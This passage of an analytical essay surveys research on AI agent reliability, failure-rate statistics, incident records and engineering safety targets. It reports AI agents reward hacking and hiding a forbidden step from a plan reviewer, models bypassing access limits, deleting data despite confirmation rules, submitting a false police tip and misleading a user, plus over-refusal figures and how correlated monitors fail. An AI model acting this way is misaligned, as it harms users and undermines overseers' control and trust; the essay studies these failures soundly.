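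Most methods trained a model on material it had written itself. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model produce non-sycophantic answers and then trained it to give such answers by default. The model could already give the better answer, and half an hour of training made it do so more often. This is strong evidence that much of the error did not occur because the model was too small. Chen and colleagues also restricted the training objective in one run and the data in another, and concluded that the objective mattered more. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

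These experiments only reduced the errors, and the gains varied widely. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the figures Chen and colleagues give for their full set-up include 23% and 29%. There is no evidence to show whether a better objective would close the rest of the gap or whether that would require a larger model.

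Human researchers did less well than the agents. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each, and the best human idea for deception closed 20% of the gap. The comparison is weak evidence of who has better ideas, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

The safety gains may also have come with losses that the study did not measure. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered a model's results in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check could miss small losses and losses in other abilities. For instance, a model might resist harmful requests better partly because it had become too quick to refuse harmless ones. In later runs on larger models, the researchers did reject methods that caused more needless refusals.

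One of those runs used a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. So the approach is not limited to small models, at least for failures an audit can find.

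Chen and colleagues found that the agents themselves engaged in reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting does raise the expected best score. If chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of ten submissions will average about 3 points above the true value. Averaging repeated scores instead of keeping the best would remove the incentive.

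Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed suspected cheating, so it may have missed the kinds it was best at hiding, and the 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

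Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because a model that has learned to admit uncertainty could learn to guess again if the next stage of training rewards guessing. Developers would then have to correct the rewards in later stages too, rather than fix the behaviour once.

The method also needs a test for each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research consists of tasks whose results are hard to judge, and that AI agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. An agent can reduce sycophancy on a benchmark because the benchmark contains the right answers. When nobody knows the right answers,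 the agent can only optimise for what its graders believe, so it is also rewarded for errors they miss.

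## Records of agents in tests and in use

Most experiments described so far graded single answers. An agent browses websites, edits files or changes bookings, often over many steps, before anyone looks at the result. A mistake at one step can ruin the later ones. Researchers have counted agents' errors in tests with known answers, and a few companies have published records of what their systems did outside such tests.

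### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the paper used only the other 26. Every agent attempted every task five times.

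Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails, or data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it is right.
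- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Safety violations were much rarer in the newer models, and most of the rest were mild. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. But GPT-4o, an older model, judged what counted as a violation. The sample was also small. Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, so an agent that broke a rule in 2% of runs would have a 7% chance of showing no violations.

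Calibration also improved, especially in Claude models, but nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Even perfect calibration may not show a user which results to check, for example when an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. The newer models were better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rewording the request hurt performance more, and on GAIA it clearly lowered several models' accuracy. This may be partly because an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a different web search and never recover.

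Consistency barely improved in two years, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Part of the result may come from how they measured consistency, though. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)²

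The consistency score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. Over many runs, a weak agent that succeeds 5% of the time on every task would score 0.81, and a strong one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 0.36. Some small models may therefore be consistent because they fail reliably. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for models that were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

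The settings may also have favoured older models. Where they could, the researchers set the software to pick the most likely token every time, which removes most of the randomness, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. These problems make the result weak evidence that capability reduces consistency, especially since Graham and colleagues found larger models more consistent on exam questions. But they don't account for the practical finding that agents able to solve a task often fail it on another attempt.

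While an agent still makes mistakes, its owner can't tell from accuracy alone whether to keep it away from a few tasks that it always fails or to check everything it does. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that always succeeds, which is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

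The reply is convincing for agents in use today. It doesn't establish the paper's further claim that reliability is independent of capability, and the fall in safety violations suggests that the two often improve together. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given early warning of real failures, including one in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They didn't test that assistant, so this is a judgement in hindsight.

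### How success falls with the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, and the length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

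A 50% success rate is too low for most work that people would leave to an agent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task can be at higher success rates. Suppose that the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time, and that any failure ruins the whole task. This is a constant hazard, as in radioactive decay, and the horizon T is the agent's half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

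0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

For a horizon of 27 hours, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time is

27 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.39 hours

or about 23 minutes. For a success rate of 99.9%, it is a little over 2 minutes. So a model that can do more than three days' work half the time would be trustworthy, by this standard, only with jobs that take a person less than half an hour.

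However, the model implies no minimum failure rate. For a one-hour task, it puts the failure rate at about 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes, 13% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 2.5% for a model with a 27-hour horizon. These figures are rough because METR changed its tasks between measurements, and they depend on Ord's assumption. Even so, failures on a task of fixed length have clearly become much rarer as models have improved.

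The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so it lags by about six doublings. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, which made the lag almost four years. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would cut the lag to under two years if the pace continued.

### Does the constant hazard fit?

Ord compared his model with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were.

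Later analyses give less support to a constant hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that researchers have fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard probably declines after all.

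The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. The table compares four curves for a model with a 27-hour horizon. The second has METR's form, with the slope set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | Chance of completing a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
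| METR's form (log-logistic) | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 27% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |

The other three curves predict higher success rates than a constant hazard does on very long tasks but lower ones on short tasks, so the figure of 23 minutes looks optimistic. All the figures for 99%, though, are extrapolations from curves fitted to a wide range of success rates. Measuring a 99% success rate directly would take many runs on short tasks and a nearly perfect answer key. If 2% of the tasks had wrong official answers, even a flawless agent would score 98%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also found that another statistical model predicted success in METR's data better than METR's baseline method.

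Zhao shows that we can't tell from the curves whether an agent's risk of failure, or hazard, declines as it works. Some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote. Suppose the agent's half-life is 10 hours on half the tasks of each length and 1 hour on the other half. Its average success rate is then 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give only about 4% at ten, so the hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that METR's usual curves are even compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

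Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed four times at a task as to succeed once at a similar task four times as long, because the total risk is the same. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means the hazard rises as the agent works.

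That conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps the two versions shared, and much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to use. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, even if the agent doesn't get worse as it goes on. Either explanation is a reason to split a long job into short ones and check the work in between, but only if each piece makes sense without the rest.

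Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, so many failures would recur on a retry. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that the random share of error grows with the length of reasoning, because that share can grow and still be small.

These curves measure how often agents complete tasks, not how often they cause harm. An agent that gives up on a task counts as a failure even if it damages nothing, and one that finishes counts as a success even if it broke a rule along the way. If one failure in 1,000 were harmful, a 1% failure rate would mean one harmful failure in 100,000 tasks. To estimate the share of failures that are harmful, someone has to look at what agents do.

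### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Several of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Some agents submitted sensitive forms that they should have left alone. Others exploited a software flaw or got around limits on their access. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

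In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and perform them. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. A well-meaning person would be unlikely to send such a tip, but submitting the form is an obvious next step for an agent told to complete sample tasks on a page that has one.

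Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. These errors look more like the result of training that rewards finished tasks, as in reward hacking, than like shortcuts that save effort, because stopping would usually have taken less computation. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but the review doesn't establish how much this will help. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in the meantime the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

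Longer thinking can even help an agent justify ignoring an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a session in an automated audit where the model had been reminded to get the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting data. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, then decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough authorisation and deleted 120 jobs. Claude Opus 5 used tools recklessly much less often than earlier models did, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Claude Opus 4.8.

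### What one in 10,000 means

Anthropic also monitors its models' work inside the company. It reports that Claude Opus 5 and its earlier versions tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and seriously misled users about how they had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01%. In one case of misleading a user, the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the answer options. It guessed which option the answer key would list as correct and presented that option as the result of its calculation.

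The rates for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, were similar. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports rates below 0.01% for getting around restrictions, and below 0.0002% for clearly dishonest behaviour and for unauthorised transfers of data.

In a billion completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 attempts to get around a restriction, and a rate of 0.0002% would mean 2,000 clearly dishonest acts. These are upper limits, since Anthropic says only that the actual rates are lower than these percentages. The data come from internal use, including some evaluations, so the rates among customers may differ.

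An agent can produce hundreds of completions (single outputs from the model) during a task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% risk of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one attempt. In practice the attempts probably cluster, because an agent can only get around a restriction if it meets one. If it meets one in every 1,000 completions, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that it tries to get around one restriction in ten.

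The average rate is therefore a poor guide to difficult situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of an outside cybersecurity test with the model's usual safeguards off.

### Driverless cars

The longest public safety record of an AI system acting in the world comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis run on different technology from chat assistants. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but injury crashes are much harder to overlook than an agent's mistakes on a website, and the comparison with human drivers is what matters most to a passenger.

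The same cars failed in a situation that most human drivers handle easily. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that several of them entered a construction closure on a freeway, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

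Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided at the closures, so these failures don't appear in the count of injury crashes. Even if one had caused a crash, it would barely have changed an average over 270 million miles. An 82% fall in injuries is still a large benefit. But a fleet can have a good average and still make a systematic error in a rare situation, and cars that run the same software can all make that error on the same day.

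### Errors that never reach the record

A monitor can only count the errors it detects. If it detects a tenth of them, the true rate is ten times the recorded one. Monitors are probably worst at detecting errors that look like good work. The police in Philadelphia did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than two months after Claude sent it.

A company can easily miss an incident in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2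 million for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is fairly reassuring about break-ins of that kind, but Claude may be poor at spotting errors that it would make itself.

The tasks in a record also change over time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR's original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, and METR has needed longer ones as models improved. Users also change the tasks when they give a better agent harder work. Suppose an old agent makes a harmful error in 1% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and a new agent halves both rates. If long tasks were 10% of the old agent's work and are 60% of the new one's, the overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 3.2%. The new agent would look less safe, although it is safer on both short and long tasks. If users moved to easier tasks instead, the record could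 hide a real decline in safety.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October review, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. It had good reasons, but the omissions prevent outsiders from checking how serious the cases were. Fortune also mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. A company that looks harder for such behaviour and publishes more of what it finds will appear to have less safe models. Nobody can turn OpenAI's six reports into a rate or compare them with Anthropic's without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents performed and how hard the company searched.

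## What safety targets can ask for

Even with a complete record of an AI system's errors, someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades ago and addressed it partly by setting numerical targets. The most famous is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### Limits that depend on severity

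The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows an airliner's systems to fail more often if the failure would do less harm. The table shows the limits in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which are averages over all the hours that aircraft of a given type will fly.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
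| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided the overall limit by 100 to get one in a billion hours for each.

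The number in a safety target also means little without its unit. An AI service that answered a billion requests a day could meet a target of one catastrophe per billion requests and still cause about 365 a year.

The separate limit for each level of severity is more useful to borrow for AI. The catastrophic limit is a million times stricter than the minor one. By contrast, the safety score that Rabanser and colleagues give to agents weights a severe violation only four times as heavily as a mild one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores the same as one that commits a mild violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare disasters, and they treat any decline in it as breaking a hard constraint. But within the score, a drop in mild violations can still offset a rise in severe ones, which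 separate limits would prevent.

### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard, IEC 61508, for electronic systems that keep other equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives their limits from *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on such systems. The middle column is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the last is for those needed more often or all the time.

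| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) gives the same hourly figures and adds that the standard does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rabanser and colleagues are wrong to say that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. That is ten times too strict for a function that is rarely needed, and as an hourly rate it would be the limit for SIL 1, the weakest level.

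A SIL applies to the protective function, not to whatever it protects against. Suppose an agent tries to delete a production database once a year, and a separate program that blocks deletions fails 1 time in 100. A deletion then gets through about once a century, even though the agent is far less reliable than that. This assumes the blocking program is no more likely to fail when the agent does.

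These numbers mainly describe parts that wear out or break at random. *Concepts and Requirements* defines a systematic failure, such as a software bug, as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. The IEC (2003) acknowledges in its related standard for the process industry that engineers can assess many such causes only qualitatively. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software developers therefore meet a SIL by using increasingly rigorous methods, not by measuring how often the software fails. The FAA takes a similar approach to complex systems, because nobody can test every state they might be in. Critics who want proof that an AI system's failure rate is one in a billion are asking for evidence that aviation regulators don't require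 for software.

Most of a trained model's errors are systematic in the engineers' sense, including many that researchers count as random when they compare repeated runs. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 1,000, that tendency comes from its parameters, and every copy of the model has it. The usual remedy is rigorous software development, which includes checking the code against written requirements. This is hard to apply to a language model because no one wrote its parameters by hand or can check them line by line. In 2025 the aviation industry was still drafting its guidelines for machine learning, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025).

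### As low as reasonably practicable

British law takes another approach that doesn't need a fixed number. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

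This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives no formula for how much more, but says the factor can be larger when the risk is larger. In the earlier example of a $10,000 error that becomes exponentially rarer with computation, a factor of ten would require 23 extra steps, which would cost 2.3 cents and make the error ten times rarer.

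Regulators can combine the rule with numerical limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Between such limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

The ALARP standard, under which risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", suits errors that can be avoided with more money, time or effort, because it takes into account how much of these the next improvement would need. It is harder to apply to a new technology such as AI, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually decides by comparing an employer's precautions with established good practice, and AI has little of that. Where there is none, HSE weighs the risk against the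 money, time and effort needed to reduce it, which for AI means estimating harms that companies often can't measure.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials. If each trial is an hour of operation, that is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials.

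Butler and Finelli of NASA used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Engineers instead calculate figures like 10⁻⁹ from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours and only a joint failure is dangerous, they multiply the two rates.

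A clean test is also weak evidence of safety when failures are too rare to be likely to show up in the number of trials run. If the true rate is one in a million, 1,000 trials will show no failures 99.9% of the time. If it is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse, they will still show none 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any feasible number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative. More varied prompts don't help, as long as the trials are independent and harm is equally likely in each. The paper adds that the problem gets worse if the model recognises tests and adopts a single policy for all of them, because even varied tests would then reveal only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

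The 3/n rule also requires test tasks that resemble real ones. A million error-free runs on flight bookings give almost no evidence of how an agent handles a failing database.

Another method, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), estimates after each test an upper limit on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Testing stops when this limit falls below a chosen threshold, and the method keeps the probability of stopping too early low. The limit is a useful target for a developer who can repair or block each kind of failure once it appears. But the number of tests still restricts how low a threshold the method can justify, and the estimate covers only inputs drawn from the same mix as the test inputs.

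### Checks that fail together

Developers often try to get around these limits by adding checks. If three independent monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, all three will miss the same action only once in a million times (0.01³). Each monitor's 1% miss rate is easy to verify with a few hundred or a few thousand tests.

Now suppose that 10% of each monitor's misses have a shared cause that makes all three fail. The chance that all of them miss an action is then

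0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for almost all of this, so a fourth or fifth monitor with the same weakness would hardly help. To miss only about two actions in a million with three monitors, shared causes would have to account for no more than one miss in 10,000.

Redundancy supports a much weaker claim when there is no evidence that the checks fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo that holds however the failures depend on one another. If three checks each pass 1,000 tests, the result limits the chance of all three failing together to about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, the same limit that 3,000 tests of the whole system would give. Assuming independence and multiplying the three separate limits would give about three in 100 million.

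Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that also accounts for right answers and the models' stated probabilities. It too found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. It also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

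Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that one wrong option may be closer to the truth than the others, so better models would pick it even if they had nothing else in common. Their measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which matters more for a monitor than which wrong answer the monitor gives.

Later studies report even stronger agreement, but they exaggerate parts of it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is good evidence against relying on a simple vote, although the weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers because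 at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for people. But three perfectly informed forecasters who all gave an event a 70% chance would also make identical errors, whether or not it happened, without sharing any flaw. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the models' shared error comes from shared flaws rather than uncertainty about the future.

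None of these figures gives the share of a monitor's misses that have a common cause, which a safety calculation needs. In such cases, the FAA sensibly counts failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that rule, two language models that check each other's work would count as one check until someone showed that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned that even software written from scratch by separate teams may fail on the same inputs. A program that blocks deletion commands is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on the model reading the situation correctly.

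### Choosing which error to make

A check can also fail by stopping something harmless. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Stopping the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it go ahead has an expected cost of pM. Stopping it is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

p > F/(F + M)

This has the same form as the rule for abstaining from uncertain answers. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the smaller the chance of harm that justifies intervening.

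The best system is therefore not the one that makes the fewest errors. In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied this idea to human judgement in what they called error management theory. If one mistake was much more harmful than its opposite over our evolutionary past, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. Someone with such a bias would often be wrong, but might be very good at staying alive. For example, a person who is quick to see snakes will waste a moment on some sticks, but is less likely to miss a real snake and die from its bite.

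The theory supports cautious actions more clearly than biased beliefs. A medical assistant can put the chance of a heart attack at 2% and still tell the patient to call an ambulance. If it raised its estimate to 60% to get the same result, it would mislead the patient and distort later decisions that depend on the number. A safety target should therefore require accurate probabilities and build caution into the threshold for acting.

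Caution can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and developers can measure how often this happens. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of these questions outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that safety doesn't require a fixed rate of such refusals.

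False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The filter is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 101 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss may well be that harmful when the request is for help with a dangerous virus, but not when it is for a rude joke.

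A system can raise more false alarms if each one does less harm. It can ask "Do you really want to delete this?" much more often than it refuses, because answering takes a user a few seconds, whereas a refusal may keep them from finishing the task. But each question also uses up attention. A person who has approved 1,000 harmless requests in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

A target can require a model to abstain or hand over to a person when the probability of harm exceeds a set threshold. This works best for errors caused by missing information that the model can recognise as missing. It works poorly at very low thresholds, because a model would have to distinguish a 0.001% risk from a 0.1% one, and current agents are often badly overconfident at much higher levels. For severe harms, a rule about the type of action, such as no permanent deletion without a person's approval,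 is easier to check. Software has to enforce the rule, because instructions to the model can fail. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 deleted 120 jobs just after being reminded to get confirmation first.

### Limits on what one error can do

Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the rest of the aircraft to survive the failure. The same rule would have protected PocketOS by requiring that no single call could erase both the database and its backups, however reliable the agent was.

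A limit on the damage an agent can do is easier to verify than an error rate. Checking that the agent has no password for the backups takes minutes, whereas showing that it deletes data less than once in a million tasks takes three million clean runs. The limit also applies whatever caused the mistake, whether a random error, a shared misconception or a badly chosen goal. It is therefore the best protection against kinds of error that nobody has thought of, provided the agent can't get around it.

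The FAA also asks manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as practical. A broken backup does no harm until someone needs it, when it is too late to fix it. Targets for AI could include how quickly a company notices an error. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, went unreported for more than two months.

Damage limits are less useful for advice. A company can restrict an agent's spending to $100, but it can't easily control what a patient does after being told the wrong dose. Damage limits also reduce what an agent can do for people, since an agent with no access to live systems can't repair one that fails overnight.

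### Comparison with people

When an AI system takes over a job that people already do, a natural target is for it to do less harm than they do. This avoids having to justify a number from scratch, and Waymo's comparison of injury crashes shows that a company can measure whether it meets the target. The target also takes into account the harm of waiting. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until they injure no one would leave more people hurt.

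However, Waymo's trouble with road closures showed that a better average can hide an error that a whole fleet shares. A comparison with people should therefore cover the worst day as well as the average. It should also include total harm when AI makes an activity much more common. If the error rate halves but people use the service ten times as much, there will be five times as many errors.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many AI companies now judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines, such as human performance. If a company compares each model with the previous one, small increases can add up. Under a limit of 10% more risk per release, risk could double in eight releases even though every model passed.

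### Should a budget include errors that training rewards?

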